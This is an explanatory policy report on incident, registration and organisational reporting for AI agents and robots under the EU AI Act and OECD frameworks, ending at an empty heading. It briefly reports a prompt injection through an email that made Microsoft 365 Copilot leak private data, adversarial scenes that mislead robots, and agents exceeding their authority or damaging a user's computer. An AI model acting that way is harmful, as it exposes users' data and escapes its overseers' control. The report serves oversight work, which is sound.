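# Reporting requirements for AI agents and robots: what should be covered, and why it is difficult

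## What is AI reporting, and why do agents and robots strain it?

In AI reporting, organisations that build or use artificial intelligence give information about it to outsiders, such as government agencies, international bodies and sometimes the general public. The law requires some of this reporting, and the rest is voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine similar systems in older US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and pharmaceuticals, to see which of their methods might suit AI.

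Current laws and voluntary schemes provide for four kinds of reporting. An organisational report is a periodic account of how a company or agency manages AI risk. An incident report describes one event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Continuing reports cover a system while it is in service, and ideally record both how much people use it and how well it works. Registration puts a system on an official list before anyone uses it.

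The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, contains versions of the last three. They apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for products and uses that could seriously threaten safety or rights. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for high-risk uses in sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

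AI reporting is easiest when one company supplies a product with one stated purpose and a person decides what to do with its output. Agents and robots often meet neither condition.

### Agents, robots and the companies behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal with some independence, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. If someone asks an agent to book a train to Lyon for under €80, it can search several sites, pick a train, fill in the passenger's details and pay. A chatbot would list some trains and leave the buying to the user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, notes that agents can cause harm directly, whereas chatbots often cause it when a person acts on what they produce.

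An embodied AI system is a machine whose physical movement is directed by AI, such as a driverless car or a small robot that delivers groceries along the pavement. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place such machines where agents and classical robots overlap. They have the autonomy and reasoning that an ordinary factory arm lacks, along with a body, which most software agents don't have. They can therefore hit, cut or bump into people. Perlo and colleagues also concede that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term, and that researchers have studied robot safety for decades.

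An AI agent or robot can involve up to three types of organisation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines them in its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. A model developer designs, builds and trains an AI model. An application developer builds a product or service around a model and offers it to others. A deployer uses that product in a real setting and typically controls it day to day.

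One company can hold all three roles, but with agents they are often split between companies. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The company that sells an agent therefore often did not train the model inside it.

### One robot, four kinds of report

In an invented example, a supermarket chain in an EU country delivers groceries with small wheeled robots bought from a robotics company. The robots' software handles steering and braking. A language model on a third company's servers reads the order, plans the route and finds a way around obstacles. One evening, roadworks close the pavement. The model consults an online map service and sends the robot along a cycle path, where a cyclist swerves to avoid it, falls and breaks a hip.

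The chain is the deployer, the robotics company is the application developer, and the third company is the model developer. Suppose also that the AI Act's rules for high-risk products already apply and cover the robot.

The first step is registration, which lets authorities, and in most cases the public, find out which systems exist and who is responsible for them. Article 49 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider (here the robotics company, because it sells the robot under its own name) to register itself and its system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. But the duty applies only to a list of sensitive uses, such as law enforcement and border control. The list does not include carrying groceries, so the robot could count as a high-risk product and still never appear in the database.

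An entry would not have helped much anyway, because providers do not have to name the supplier or version of an underlying model. Annex VIII of the EU AI Act requires the provider's name and address, the system's trade name and intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, the countries where it is sold, and whether it is still in service. A conscientious provider might mention the model under "operating logic". The supermarket chain would not have to register either, because the only deployers with that duty are public bodies and those acting for them.

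The robotics company might also file an organisational report. The main international example is the Hiroshima framework, a voluntary scheme that the OECD runs for the G7 group of large economies. It is meant to let organisations show that they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and to spread good practice among them. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, organisations filed 25 reports in the first round, which began in February 2025. When the OECD (2026) launched a second version in May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. The OECD invites them to update their reports every year.

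The OECD's new form asks whether an organisation develops or deploys agentic systems and, if so, what controls it applies. The robotics company could truthfully tick the boxes for logging, monitoring and human interruption. A reader would learn that the company keeps logs, but not that someone had fallen off a bicycle, which model the robots use, or whether the logs capture the model's reason for choosing a cycle path.

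Several of the form's cybersecurity questions also let an organisation answer that it has delegated the matter by contract to its model or infrastructure provider. That may well be accurate, but a reader who wants to know how the work is done then needs the provider's report. Because the scheme is voluntary, the provider may never have filed one.

Ongoing reports could give their recipients more information about the robots. Article 72 in the European Commission's text requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers may supply some of the data, and the analysis must include how the system interacts with other AI systems where relevant. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, the aim is for providers to learn from experience and correct faults in time.

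The provider therefore both produces the monitoring results and is their main recipient. It must include its monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation, but Article 72 sets no timetable for sending the results to an authority. The robotics company might notice that detours onto cycle paths became more common after a certain date. It could link the change to a new model version only if its records included the version or the model developer had announced the update.

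Continuing reports are also the natural place for exposure data, which show how much a system has been used. Without these data, it is hard to judge a system's risk from its incident count. If robots injured four people in a year, that would be one injury per 5,000 trips if they made 20,000 trips, but one per 500,000 if they made two million.

Choosing a unit for measuring use also takes thought. Trips may be the wrong unit if most of the danger arises in the few minutes when a robot leaves its usual route. For a software agent, it is even harder to decide whether to count tasks, hours or individual actions. Article 72 prescribes no unit. The closest equivalent in the Hiroshima framework is a question about whether an organisation publishes statistics from aggregated usage data, but the OECD included it to learn about AI's adoption and economic effects, and an answer need not include the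 distance robots travelled.

The cyclist's fall would count as an AI incident under the OECD's definition, even though the robot never touched the cyclist. That definition, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) use in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. If the cyclist had swerved and stayed upright, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim treat near misses as a type of incident, while the OECD places events that could plausibly lead to harm in a separate category, "AI hazards".

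Under Article 73 in the European Commission's text, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product safety rules, in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days. A cyclist's broken hip would probably be serious enough to report, but a near miss would not.

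The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists detecting risks early and ensuring accountability among the aims of this duty. Wei and Heim found that systems in other industries rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two call for opposite designs. A company that expects a fine, for example, has a reason not to report. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary reporting in American health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends running mandatory, voluntary and public reporting together.

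The cyclist could report too, because Perset and colleagues designed a common format for incident reports that is open to anyone. It has 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the event, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The optional fields include the date and country of the incident, the system's name and version, its level of autonomy, how widely it is used, the organisations that developed or deployed it, and any interaction between AI systems.

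The short list of compulsory fields makes sense because a longer one would exclude people who know only part of what happened. The cyclist saw a supermarket's logo on the robot but cannot find out whose model planned the route. However, this means a valid report of the accident could leave out all three companies. Perset and colleagues allow for this and suggest that authorities may want to make more fields compulsory.

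### Where the strain comes from

These reports have gaps largely because no person chose the cycle path. An investigator can ask a delivery driver why they took a bad detour, but here no employee made the decision, and perhaps none knew of it until the cyclist complained. The same problem arises with software agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an agent with remote access to its user's computer that altered the system until the machine no longer worked, which the user had never intended.

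Explaining an incident involving an AI agent requires records of the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack these records because reporting is voluntary and the material can be sensitive. Published documentation adds little. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields across the 30 products in the *AI Agent Index*, and they found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four products.

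Reporting is also difficult because the model determines only part of what the system does. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that looks up each person's order history before giving advice. The advice is usually good, but when the order system limits the number of requests, the agent cannot see the history and gives generic answers, even though the model has not changed.

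Attackers can also manipulate an agent's or robot's surroundings. Security testers extracted private information from Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent by planting instructions in an email that the agent then processed. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker might arrange a visual scene that leads a robot to do something dangerous, and that models trained in simulation often behave differently in the physical world. In the invented case, the map may simply have been out of date. A report that included the model's name and test results but omitted the map would point investigators towards the wrong company.

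Several companies each hold part of the evidence. The supermarket chain has the complaint and the number of deliveries. The robotics company has the camera and sensor recordings, and the model developer may have a record of what the model received and produced that evening. The map service, which fits none of the three roles, knows when it last updated its map of the street.

Article 73 puts the duty to investigate on the provider alone. During the investigation, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes unless it informs the authorities first. The robotics company can comply by leaving its robot untouched in a warehouse. But if the model developer routinely replaces the model on its own servers the following week, the robot may no longer choose the cycle path when the authorities switch it on.

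## What do international frameworks now ask about agents and robots?

The OECD, which runs the Hiroshima framework, has also designed a common format for incident reports and keeps a public monitor of incidents. The format is a template that governments may adopt, so the companies behind the delivery robot would not have to use it. Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a format now, since aligning separate national schemes later would be costly.

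### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7 governments started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed. In December 2023, G7 ministers adopted a package that included a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In March 2024, the G7 committed to monitoring how organisations apply the code, with the OECD's help. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris.

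The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions, none of which mentioned agents or robots. The closest question was about "operational and cyber/physical security". Organisations answered mostly in their own words and at any length.

Bogen and colleagues, mainly from two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, studied the 24 reports filed by late November 2025. (The OECD counts 25 for the year.) Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States, and 18 of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees. The reports ranged from nine pages to 60, with Microsoft's the longest. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's report at 10 pages and OpenAI's at 30, although the companies do similar work and answered the same questions.

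The reports also differed in scope. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight answered as developers and six as deployers, while the rest took mixed or other approaches. A reader comparing two answers about testing could therefore be setting one company's general policy against another's work on a single model.

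Most answers were too general to check. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which revealed little about what a company did. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans. They described red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. About a third relied heavily on links to other web pages, whose contents can change. Someone choosing between two customer-service agents might have learned that both suppliers test their products, but not how often either agent did something it shouldn't.

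Bogen and colleagues also surveyed people who work on AI and received 110 responses. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the results may not represent the field. About half knew of the framework but not in detail. Of the 17 organisations that had helped design it, fewer than half had filed a report. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, but Bogen and colleagues still found that some of the large companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail and pointed readers to their own published documents.

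### What version 2.0 asks about agents

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. One aim was to keep up with new technology, including agentic AI. Question 14 therefore asks every organisation whether it develops or deploys agentic AI systems, described as systems that can "autonomously plan/act or use tools".

An organisation that answers yes must then say which controls it uses. The OECD lists four kinds, which the train-booking agent from the previous section can illustrate:

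- **Limits on what the agent can do.** The agent may open only approved ticket sites, for example, and may not spend more than €80.
- **Human oversight or interruption.** The agent must ask the user before it pays, or the user can stop it partway through.
- **Monitoring.** Software watches for unusual behaviour or for interactions with other agents.
- **Logging.** The company keeps a record of the agent's actions.

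The organisation can also tick "other" or "not currently implemented". Agents come up in eight more places in the questionnaire, usually as one option in a longer list.

| Question | Subject | What an organisation can report about agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | When a severe risk becomes "unreasonable" | How it takes the particular features of agentic AI into account (optional text) |
| 2 | Finding risks before and after release | Whether it looks for risks specific to agents, and for risks from several agents interacting |
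| 7A | Overall risk management | How its approach to agentic AI differs from its approach to other systems, where relevant |
| 11A | Assessing cybersecurity | Whether it analyses AI-specific threats, with "agentic security" as one example |
| 13 | Monitoring after release | Whether it can interrupt an agent's actions, override its permissions or withdraw its authority |
| 15A | Public documentation | Whether it publishes information about monitoring interactions between agents |
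| 19A | Other forms of transparency | Any further measures that relate to agents |
| 26 | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Whether it tells them when a system acts by itself or on their behalf, such as by making purchases or sending messages |

Question 2 covers interactions between agents most fully. An organisation that ticks the box for several agents must explain how it monitors its own agents' interactions with other agents, or how it assesses the risk. Question 13, on emergency controls, is easier to skip because it lacks the asterisk that marks a required answer. Question 26 covers informing an agent's users, but not informing a stranger who receives an email the agent wrote and sent.

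The tick boxes also hide large differences. A company can tick "human oversight" whether all its agents need approval before spending money or only one does. The OECD does not ask how many agents an organisation runs, what they are allowed to do, or how often someone has had to stop one.

It is not entirely clear who should answer yes to question 14. In a note, the OECD separates AI agents from "agentic AI", a term it reserves for systems of several co-ordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. A company with a single train-booking agent fits the description in brackets but not the narrower definition in the note. This is one example of a wider disagreement about what an agent is.

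### No question about robots

The same note says that agentic AI systems can operate in "physical or virtual environments", so a robot could qualify, but none of the questions are about robots. The word "physical" appears elsewhere only in an option about restricting access to servers and other hardware.

The maker of the delivery robot could still answer question 14, but the listed controls suit software better. A user who interrupts a train-booking agent will probably be left with an unfinished booking, but an operator who stops a robot on a cycle path creates an obstacle. The robot's maker would need to explain where the machine stops, how it slows down near people, and what it does when it loses its connection to the language model. The maker could include this under "other" or in its general account of risk management, but nothing in the form would prompt it to. Two robotics companies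 could therefore both give complete answers without reporting any of the same safety information.

### What the new version fixes

Version 2.0 deals best with the problem of comparing organisations' reports. Many questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so a reader can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out. The OECD also marks which questions it recommends for model developers, application developers and deployers, which should help companies that were unsure which role to answer from.

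Some questions also require more detail. Question 2A, for instance, asks who decides whether to release a system, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place. Bogen and colleagues had recommended asking about decision-making authority.

Scope is still a problem because Question 15A asks what an organisation publishes "for any of your AI products". A company could get a tick for one well-documented chatbot even if its agents have no public documentation. Reports are also still likely to contain few numbers, because many questions have a field for "metrics used" where an organisation can name a measure without giving its results.

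The answers are also no easier to verify. The OECD asks whether outsiders test an organisation's AI systems, but not whether anyone independent has checked the report. Bogen and colleagues had suggested that companies say which parts of their reports had been audited, who audited them and what the auditors found.

Much of the form will be familiar to companies that already follow EU rules. *Bridging frameworks*, a September 2026 guest article for the OECD by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, describes a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions cover topics also addressed by the AI Act or its code of practice for general-purpose models. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, or a little under half of the whole form. Companies that follow the EU rules can reuse their evidence, and the Hiroshima report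 makes their practices public in a common format.

### Early results from the new form

The OECD originally asked organisations to report by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analytical review. That review has not yet appeared, and it will now include reports filed up to 15 January 2027, according to *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD staff article from 23 November 2026. OECD staff have already published some early findings from the 31 reports that arrived between June and September. More than 31 organisations had pledged to report.

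The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) reports that 26 of these 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Some have only a few internal research agents, while others have put agent features into thousands of product releases. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for finding risks from agents, and 16 described how they deal with agents in their wider risk management.

Only eight described assessing the whole system, including an agent's tools, data, memory, connections and surroundings as well as its model. These details matter in cases like the delivery robot's, where the model relied on an outside map. One of the eight was a business with fewer than ten employees, so the approach does not require a large safety department.

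The other 18 may also assess whole systems without having said so, since the form has no direct question about this. All 31 organisations volunteered to report, and they may well be more careful than those that did not. Still, the results are more useful than those of the first round, which had no question about special practices for agents, so readers could not count how many companies had them.

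### The common format for incident reports

Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible fields for their format from four sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the OECD's portal for product recalls, its incident monitor, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. They kept ten fields that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled gaps, for a total of 29.

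The definitions behind the format are broad enough to cover agents. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) say that an incident can arise from interactions between AI systems, "including agentic AI systems". They add that several small incidents can together amount to a serious one, which could matter for an agent that makes the same minor mistake in thousands of accounts. The format also accepts near misses, which a person can report by choosing "hazard" as the severity.

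The fields themselves give only a partial picture of what an agent did. The seven compulsory ones, which the previous section listed, include the system's relation to the event and the type of harm, but not its autonomy. An optional field offers four levels of autonomy:

1. The system only supports a human, who takes the action.
2. A human is "in the loop", for example to approve actions.
3. A human is "on the loop", supervising and able to step in.
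4. The system acts with the human "out of the loop".

The field records the system's maximum autonomy, which may differ from its autonomy during the incident. Suppose an agent can work unattended, but its user was approving each step when it deleted the wrong folder. The correct entry would still be the highest level, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that nobody was watching.

No field covers the tools an agent used, the permissions it had or the accounts it could reach. The reporter can tick a box if the incident involved several AI systems interacting, but an ordinary database or map service would not count. An optional list of tasks, which Perset and colleagues took from the OECD's 2022 classification, includes object detection, content generation and planning, but not moving around or handling objects. Someone reporting a robot accident would have to choose "other" or the task the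 software was doing at the time.

The format captures physical harm better, because "physical" is an option in the compulsory field for type of harm, and an optional field records deaths and injuries. But it has no field for whether a machine was involved. If a robot knocks someone over and a chatbot gives someone else dangerous medical advice, both reports will list physical harm by an AI system. An analyst who wanted to count robot accidents would have to read the descriptions.

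Self-driving vehicles do appear in an appendix, in examples of how AI can contribute to an incident. In one example, a car misreads road signals and crashes, which makes the AI system the "direct cause". Perset and colleagues limit that category to malfunctions and wrong outputs, which leaves some doubt about how to classify an incident where an agent follows its instructions correctly but does damage along the way. Different people might classify the same event as "contributing factor", "human error" or "other".

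### How the OECD's monitor finds incidents

According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD currently compiles its public record of incidents from news articles rather than these forms, and is still developing a process for accepting reports from the public.

The articles come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD selects events with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car". Two language models, GPT-4o mini and then GPT-4o, classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. They then classify the individual articles, and the most common classification becomes the final one. A third model writes a summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm, using articles from three news outlets. It also checks whether the monitor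 already has an entry for the event.

By early December 2026, the monitor held about 19,500 incidents and hazards. The OECD says it analyses around 1,000 AI events a day. It says in one place that about ten of these a day end up in the monitor, and in another that the average is 30.

Some entries show the limits of automatic sorting. On 1 December 2026, the OECD's monitor, AIM, listed a test of OpenAI's models as an incident, although the company network they broke into was simulated. The entry also combined the test with real cyberattacks on the Canadian government, which had a separate entry that day. The hazards listed that day included a forecast of collapsing asset prices and a plan to put a data centre in space. A near miss with a delivery robot would also be classed as a hazard.

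The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably contains only some of the world's incidents. The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian will probably make the local news, but journalists may never hear about an office agent that deletes a client's files. The company may fix the damage quietly, or not realise that an agent was responsible. Near misses are even less likely to attract coverage, because there may be no injury, complaint or lawsuit.

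Language also affects which incidents are found. The AI Incident Database (2026), which also relies heavily on news, added 109 entries between February and April 2026, including older cases it had missed. It had been searching news sources in south-eastern Europe for more.

Changes in the totals are also hard to interpret. TIME reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but notes that growing media attention explains part of the increase. The OECD's monitor can show incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts cases into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. But shares of coverage don't measure how often accidents happen. If journalists wrote twice as many articles about new AI products, the share of incidents would fall even if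 agents and robots caused just as much harm as before.

The monitor also stops collecting articles too soon to record most explanations. It collects them for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. If a newspaper covered the cyclist's fall the next morning, and investigators discovered three months later that the robot's map was out of date, the monitor would probably list their finding as a new event and leave the accident's entry with the summary written in the first few days.

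## How should an AI agent be defined for reporting?

A company with a single train-booking agent may not know whether the OECD's question about agentic AI applies to it. A wrong guess matters little in a voluntary scheme, but when reporting is compulsory, the definition determines which companies must file, and some will have a reason to interpret it narrowly. Inria (2026), the French computing research institute, noted in July that agentic AI still had no broadly accepted legal or technical definition.

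### What existing definitions share

In the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto look for common ground among existing definitions. They identify the features mentioned most often and match them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. Under that definition, an AI system has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. Systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after release.

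*OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, reports how often each element came up in the 18 sources reviewed. The last column below applies the elements to the train-booking agent.

| Element of an AI system | How often definitions of agents include it | In the train-booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | All 18 sources | A ticket to Lyon for under €80 |
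| Outputs | All 18, typically as actions | Searches, a completed form, a payment |
| Autonomy | Most | It picks the train itself |
| Influence on the environment | Often | It reserves a seat and spends money |
| Adaptiveness | Often | It tries another site if one is down |
| Inference | Often, but sometimes only by implication | It works out which fares fit the request |
| Data and input | 4 of 18 | Timetables, prices and the user's request |

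An email spam filter would also fit almost every row. It has an objective, adapts as spammers change their wording and moves messages without asking. Moving a message is an action, so even the emphasis on actions doesn't exclude the filter. The common features therefore describe agents well but do little to distinguish them from other AI.

Companies often use "AI agent" and "agentic AI" interchangeably, but the OECD distinguishes between them here, as it does in the Hiroshima form. According to the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, uses tools as needed to reach its goals and adapts to changing circumstances. The train-booking agent fits that description. If one agent planned a conference, a second booked the travel and a third negotiated with hotels, the co-ordinated group would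 be agentic AI.

Aranda and Sugimoto also distinguish autonomy from agency, according to PPC Land. Autonomy is the ability to act without direct human involvement, while agency includes setting goals independently, reasoning over long periods and changing strategy. A thermostat has some autonomy but no agency. Aranda and Sugimoto's four grades of autonomy closely match the levels in the OECD's incident format.

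None of this gives a regulator a threshold for deciding which systems must be reported. The OECD presents the paper as a foundation for later work, which it suggests could sort systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact.

### How Singapore, the US and the UK define agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents. It describes agentic AI systems as systems that use AI agents to plan across several steps towards a specified objective. IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but it lists the usual parts: a language model, instructions, memory, planning, tools, and protocols for communicating with tools and other agents. IMDA added case studies in May 2026, including some on systems with several agents and on agents from outside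 suppliers, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". NIST also calls these systems "AI agents" and "agentic AI". The request covers only systems that can affect "external state", meaning that they can make persistent changes outside themselves. It excludes chatbots and document-retrieval systems unless someone has set them up to act autonomously.

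Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects agentic systems to show four capabilities to some extent: perception, planning or something like reasoning, action, and learning and memory. It excludes chatbots without external tools, though it has seen them described as "AI agents", and narrow, task-specific agents that cannot learn new approaches. When the ICO (2026) announced this work in January, it suggested that personal agents could one day pay for goods and book flights. The work is an early look at the technology, not formal guidance.

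Suppose an online shop uses a single agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and pays refunds of up to €50, but cannot learn new ways of working. NIST's definition would cover it, because a refund is a lasting change outside the system. IMDA's probably would too, because the agent takes several steps towards a goal. The ICO might well exclude it as too limited, and the OECD would class it as an AI agent but not as agentic AI. None of these documents creates a reporting duty, so the differences do little harm yet.

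### How agents work, and what legal definitions miss

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that official definitions often describe the wrong thing. They compared 11 definitions, mostly from governments and international bodies, with technical documentation from six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. On their account, a language model becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop:

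1. The model produces some text.
2. The software reads the text as a request to use a tool, such as a ticket site's search function.
3. The software carries out the request.
4. It adds the result to the text that the model will process next.
5. It repeats these steps until it reaches a stopping condition.

Osmond and Jego find recurring mistakes in how AI agents are defined. Many definitions credit software with human faculties such as judgement. Some, including those of the European Commission and the EU's data protection supervisor, reserve the word "agentic" for groups of agents, although a single agent with access to a live database can do a lot of damage. The same criticism applies to the OECD's 2026 terms. Other definitions mention learning, although agents normally run on a model that stays fixed after release. Their apparent memory usually comes from software that fetches saved text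 and adds it to the model's input.

The fourth mistake is to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego think the loop makes agents different in kind from chatbots, but the EU AI Act, for example, puts both on one scale when it refers to "varying levels of autonomy".

They conclude that current rules are too broad, covering systems with no special risks, and too narrow, missing the engineering decisions that matter, such as which tools a developer lets the model use. A model's sophistication is also a poor measure of its agency. A state-of-the-art model that only writes text has no agency, while an older one can have a lot if it runs in a loop and can change a database. This is a problem for the Hiroshima framework, which grew out of a code of conduct for "advanced" AI.

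Parts of Osmond and Jego's argument are already out of date, because they judged Singapore on guidance from 2020 and NIST on a framework from 2023, and both bodies' 2026 definitions centre on tools. Their objection to levels is also too strong. A loop may be either present or absent, but a person can approve every action inside it, only payments above €80, or nothing. Their own proposed definition includes "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree.

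They also describe an agent as strictly bounded by its permissions and its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. Permissions can be a firm limit if software enforces them. Instructions are weaker because a model may not follow them, and IMDA lists actions beyond an agent's authority among the main risks. Osmond and Jego are more convincing when they say that regulators can audit permissions, whereas it is hard to see how anyone would audit whether software "reasons".

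### Drawing the line by features

A regulator could list features such as planning, tool use and memory, and cover any system that has them. The application developer could check this easily, because it assembled the software around the model. Outsiders can often tell from a trial or the documentation that a product uses tools. Planning is harder to establish, because a product may display a list of steps while following a script, or plan extensively without displaying anything.

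Such a list would also cover many ordinary products. A chatbot that searches the web may decide what to look up, use a search tool and remember earlier conversations.

A firm could also escape the definition without making its product safer. It could fix the order of the main steps and call the product a "workflow", while leaving the model free to choose what happens within each step. If the definition required memory, the firm could sell memory as a separate add-on. If it required learning, the firm could truthfully say that its model had not changed since release.

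### Drawing the line by degree

A regulator could instead measure how much of an agent a system is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can change its environment), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). They warn that without gradations, regulators may apply the same standards to very different systems, which would burden some needlessly and leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of others.

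Their autonomy scale runs from 0 to 5 and is adapted from the levels used for driverless cars. At level 2, a person must be ready to take control at any time. At level 3, the agent does most of the work but depends on a person for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight. To measure the complexity of goals, they suggest counting the steps in the tasks an agent completes and comparing that count with the number of steps a human would need.

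The efficacy score depends on where an agent operates and how much it can change there. An agent that can only observe gets 0. For all others, the scores in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix equal the sum of two parts. An agent gets 1, 2 or 3 points for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact. It gets 0 more points if it operates in a simulation, 1 if it can affect the real world only through people, and 2 if it acts on physical objects directly. A robot with constrained impact therefore scores 3, as does an agent with comprehensive impact in a simulation.

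This leaves a gap for software. A purchasing agent can transfer real money without going through a human or touching a physical object, so it fits none of the three environments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as initial guidance and expect others to refine it. Anyone who used it for reporting would need to add a category for live digital systems.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, concentrate on autonomy, which they define as how far an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Their five levels are named after the user's role:

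1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. **Approver.** The agent asks the user only in specified situations, such as before a risky action.
5. **Observer.** The agent acts alone while the user can only monitor it.

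Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose user wants to understand generative AI's effect on the US economy. If the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. If the user is a collaborator, they edit the agent's draft plan and share out the tasks. If the user is a consultant, the agent runs the research and asks which areas to explore further. The user can then pause the agent or request changes, but may be unable to take over. Because the model and tools are the same in each case, Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability.

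*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. One reason for stricter controls, given in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), is that an agent whose goals conflict with people's may do more harm once people have given up all control.

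However, autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs continuously without supervision but can use only a calculator. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools but asks its user for feedback. A reporting threshold based on autonomy would cover the first agent and might miss the second, which is more powerful.

The scales are also easy to confuse. On one by Morris and colleagues (2023), which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". Feng and colleagues' scale describes the user's role instead, so the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A company that reported a "level 3" agent would have to name the scale.

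The developer knows what level of autonomy it designed for, but only the deployer or user may know the level in practice, especially if they can switch approvals off. Performance tests won't reveal it. *Defining AI Agents* recommends separate tests of how much user involvement an agent requests, following Feng and colleagues, who also propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" that outsiders could consult.

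The easiest way for a firm to avoid a reporting threshold based on degree of autonomy is to add another confirmation button. If the duty applied only to agents at the observer level, a firm could escape it by adding a prompt that makes users approvers, even if most would click it without reading. IMDA warns about automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated systems too readily, and recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works.

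### Drawing the line by permissions

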